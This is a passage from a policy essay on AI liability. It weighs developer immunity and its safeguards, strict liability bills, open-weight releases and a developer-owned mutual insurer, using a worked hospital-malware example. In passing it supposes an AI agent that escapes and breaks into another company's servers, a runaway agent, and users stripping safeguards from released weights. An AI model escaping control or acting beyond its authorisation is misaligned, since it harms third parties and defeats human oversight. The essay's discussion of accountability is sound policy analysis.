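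Few certifiers could pay $2 billion, however, and some would leave the market if they had to risk it. A legislature could cap their liability at, say, $500 million and make them insure against it. If the victims had a 20% chance of winning that amount after an attack, the certifier's expected liability for this client would be $1 million a year. The certifier would probably add at least that much to its fee.

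### Protection that outlasts its purpose

Once companies have immunity, they will plan their products around it and lobby to keep it. The people who would benefit from a repeal are harder to organise, because most of them have not been hurt yet.

With an expiry date, the protection would end unless Congress voted to keep it. Ball's own reasoning supports an expiry date, because he expects that society may need a very different system once advanced AI is established. But legislators often extend laws that are due to expire. Congress originally wrote the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, and its latest extension runs to 2065. Legislators could make a review more serious by requiring officials to publish, before each vote, the number and size of the claims the protection had blocked.

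If protection expires in 2031, a developer releasing a model in 2030 will want to know whether it can be sued over an accident in 2032. Continuing to protect models released before the expiry date would make the offer more reliable, but it could produce a rush of releases just before that date. If the protection period is too short, companies may hesitate to rely on it at all, which is also the worry about the 2015 cybersecurity law.

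The table shows how far each safeguard could go in the hospital example before using up the developer's $1 million gain from joining. Each row assumes the law otherwise grants full immunity and contains no other safeguard.

| Safeguard | The developer still gains from joining if |
|---|---|
| Excluding particular harms | Victims can sue over less than about $330 million of the $2 billion loss |
| Excluding gross negligence | Victims have less than a 5% chance of proving it |
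| Requiring proof of adherence | The developer has less than a one in six chance of failing to prove it |
| Compensation fund | The developer's contributions pay less than $100 million per attack |
| Liability for careless certifiers | Certification fees rise by less than $1 million a year |
| Five-year expiry date | Setting up the compliance system costs less than $5 million |
| Public enforcement and access to records | Almost always, because companies outside face both |

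A government that wants several of these safeguards therefore has to reduce the burden of joining, for instance by accepting audits that companies already do for another regulator. It can also make staying out less attractive.

### Raising liability instead

Some lawyers, campaigners and legislators want to strengthen the threat of lawsuits, which would also make voluntary safety measures more valuable to companies. The misuse filter in the hospital example prevents $10 million of harm a year, but the developer saves only $3 million because it has a 30% chance of losing in court. Suppose a second measure would cost $4 million a year and halve the remaining risk, preventing another $5 million of harm. With a 30% chance of liability, the developer would save $1.5 million, so it would not buy the measure. If it had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would save $5 million and would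 buy the measure.

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This strict liability would also reduce companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangers. If a company has to pay whether or not it knew about a flaw, its test records are less damaging in court.

Strict liability does not help with a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. Weil's answer is to charge companies for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Say a flaw gives an agent a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million a year. To make the company pay that amount on average, a court would add this sum to the damages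 for each smaller accident:

$100 million ÷ 2% = $5 billion

A company facing such a penalty would have a strong reason to fix the flaw before the smaller accident happened. But the penalty depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.001%, the right penalty would be $500 million instead of $5 billion, and honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and $5 billion is 100 times the victims' loss. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer could then prevent a model's release by refusing to cover it.

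### Bills that would make developers pay

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has turned the case for strict liability into a model bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people or serious injury to at least 500;
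- at least $1 billion in property damage; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

These thresholds resemble those in Illinois SB 3444. That bill would have protected developers from negligence claims above the threshold, whereas this proposal would make them pay even if they had been careful. This reverses SB 3444's perverse incentive, because a developer would have a strong reason to shut down a runaway agent before the damage passed $1 billion.

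The hospital attack would probably qualify, even though a criminal directed it. The hospitals would still have to prove that this developer's model produced the malware, which could be the hardest part of their case. They would not have to show that a better filter was available. The Future of Life Institute argues that requiring victims to prove negligence is unfair when the company holds the evidence about its training and safety decisions.

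The bill would let victims bring class actions and prevent developers from forcing them into private arbitration. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay damages it owes. Victims could still bring negligence and product liability claims, so those harmed in smaller accidents would lose nothing.

Members of Congress have proposed narrower changes. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with civil and criminal penalties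 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with a much larger system of regulation. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

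Under this description, a developer would be liable if its agent escaped and broke into another company's servers. The hospital attack might not count, because the model did what its user asked. Ball's shield covers roughly the opposite cases, where a person misuses a model. Congress could in principle adopt both, holding developers responsible for what their models do autonomously while protecting certified developers from suits over what criminals do with the models.

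Higher liability could also make a safe harbour less harmful to victims. Suppose a legislature made strict liability the ordinary rule but let companies that joined a voluntary arrangement face only negligence claims. If the hospitals could always prove causation, the developer's expected liability would be $20 million a year outside the arrangement and the original $6 million inside it. Joining would cost the developer $5 million and reduce its expected liability by $14 million, while the hospitals would keep every right they have today. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) similarly recommends research on combining different approaches to liability for AI agents. The political problem is that a legislature that could pass strict liability might well have the votes to require the safety work directly.

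Governments may also be able to get companies to do some safety work without changing liability. The White House task force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A legislature that offered immunity in return for hiring an auditor could reward companies for something they were about to do anyway.

### The case against more lawsuits

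Defenders of legal protection have good reasons to worry about these proposals. After hearing the same evidence about the hospital developer's filter, one jury could clear the company and another could award $2 billion. Other developers would not learn from either verdict how good a filter has to be. A cautious company might pay a large settlement for a weak claim to avoid the risk of losing at trial, or it might withdraw a useful product.

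Existing liability law is also unclear. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer it to new rules, but that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is still unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

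Strict liability would make lawsuits somewhat more predictable, because a jury would no longer decide whether the company had been careful, though it would still decide what caused the harm and how much the victims had lost. A published standard is more useful to a company that wants to know in advance what to do. This is the best argument for a safe harbour, but it supports a clear standard more strongly than it supports full immunity.

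Plaintiffs also have reason to sue the richest company involved. Suppose a startup removes the safeguards from a frontier developer's model and sells the modified model, which causes a $2 billion disaster. A court finds the startup 90% responsible and the developer 10%. If the two are jointly and severally liable, the victims can collect the full amount from either one. If the startup goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay the full $2 billion, even though its 10% share is $200 million.

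The model bill could further weaken accountability. It exempts startups and other businesses that deploy a model from its new legal claim, so victims could use that claim only against frontier developers. They could still sue a careless startup for negligence, but they would have little reason to if it had no money. Because the developer could not use a contract to make the startup cover its damages, it would have to raise its prices or stop selling to risky customers. Suppliers of materials for medical implants stopped selling when they faced lawsuits over other companies' products.

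Supporters of strict liability can reply that someone has to bear the loss when the startup cannot pay. A developer that earned money from the model can set prices to cover the risk, require its customers to carry insurance, or check what they are building, while the patients can do none of these things. This argument is strong when the developer sells access to its model and can cut off a dangerous customer.

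It is weaker when the developer has released the model's weights because, as Ball notes, a malicious user can then often remove the safeguards with little computing power. Under the model bill, the developer would still be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or any version someone else built from it. An insurer would have to price the risk from people neither it nor the developer could identify.

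Some developers would probably stop releasing their most capable weights. Researchers and small companies would lose access to models they can study and adapt. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States could keep releasing its weights and ignore the judgments against it. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, though he said that could change.

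The model bill's supporters could answer that developers should take more care before a release that nobody can reverse. A legislature could address both points by giving open-weight developers a narrow defence. For example, a developer might escape strict liability if, before release, it had tried to remove its model's safeguards, tested what the altered model could do, and found no catastrophic abilities. It would still be liable for negligence if it tested carelessly.

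### A mutual insurer owned by AI companies

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed that frontier developers jointly own an insurer, known as a mutual, and put their own money at risk when one of them caused harm. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The proposal doesn't rely on immunity and relies little on courts. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, and Trout is a research fellow there, so all three have a professional interest in insurance as a solution.

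In a simple case, five developers share all losses equally. Each faces the same risk as the developer in the hospital example and has a $2.5 million filter, which reduces its expected liability from $6 million a year to $3 million. If one of them drops its filter, it adds $3 million a year to the group's expected losses but bears only a fifth of that, or $600,000. After saving $2.5 million on the filter, it comes out $1.9 million ahead at the other members' expense.

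The other four therefore have a financial reason to check that everyone runs a filter. The mutual could inspect each member and charge a careless one the full $3 million in extra premiums, which is more than the filter costs. It could also require the filter for coverage. After an accident, engineers from the other companies would want to know what went wrong, because the same flaw might soon cost them money again.

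Insurers have enforced standards this way before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that model codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly.

Ball points out that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other. An intermediary such as a mutual could also solve this problem by collecting incident reports from all five members and circulating the lessons without revealing business plans. It would need rules to stop members from using it to fix prices or keep new competitors out.

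Victims would keep their right to sue and would be more likely to collect, because the mutual would pay claims that could bankrupt a single member. Members would also get coverage that ordinary insurers increasingly refuse to sell. A $2 billion judgment would cost each of the five members $400 million, a large loss but one much easier to survive.

The mutual would not work if its members were immune from lawsuits, because a member that dropped the filter would add nothing to the group's losses and the other four would have no financial reason to object. Even without immunity, the mutual would require only the safety measures that save the group more in legal losses than they cost. If members had a 30% chance of losing in court, the second safety measure described earlier would save the group $1.5 million, so the group would not require any member to spend $4 million on it. Under strict liability,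 the savings would exceed the cost and the group would require the measure.

Even together, the members might not have enough money to cover a very large disaster. They also use similar training methods, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all five at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an analysis of AI insurance, suggests that catastrophic risks may need a combination of tools, such as a developers' mutual, special liability rules, a government backstop, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

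Companies might not join the mutual insurer. The richest developers can pay most claims themselves, and they may not want to let competitors inspect their models or to share a careless rival's losses. A law requiring every frontier developer to carry insurance would give them a reason to join, provided a company could not comply by setting up an insurer that covered only itself. The law would also make losing coverage a serious punishment for members that ignored the mutual's standards, because they would have to find another insurer or stop operating.
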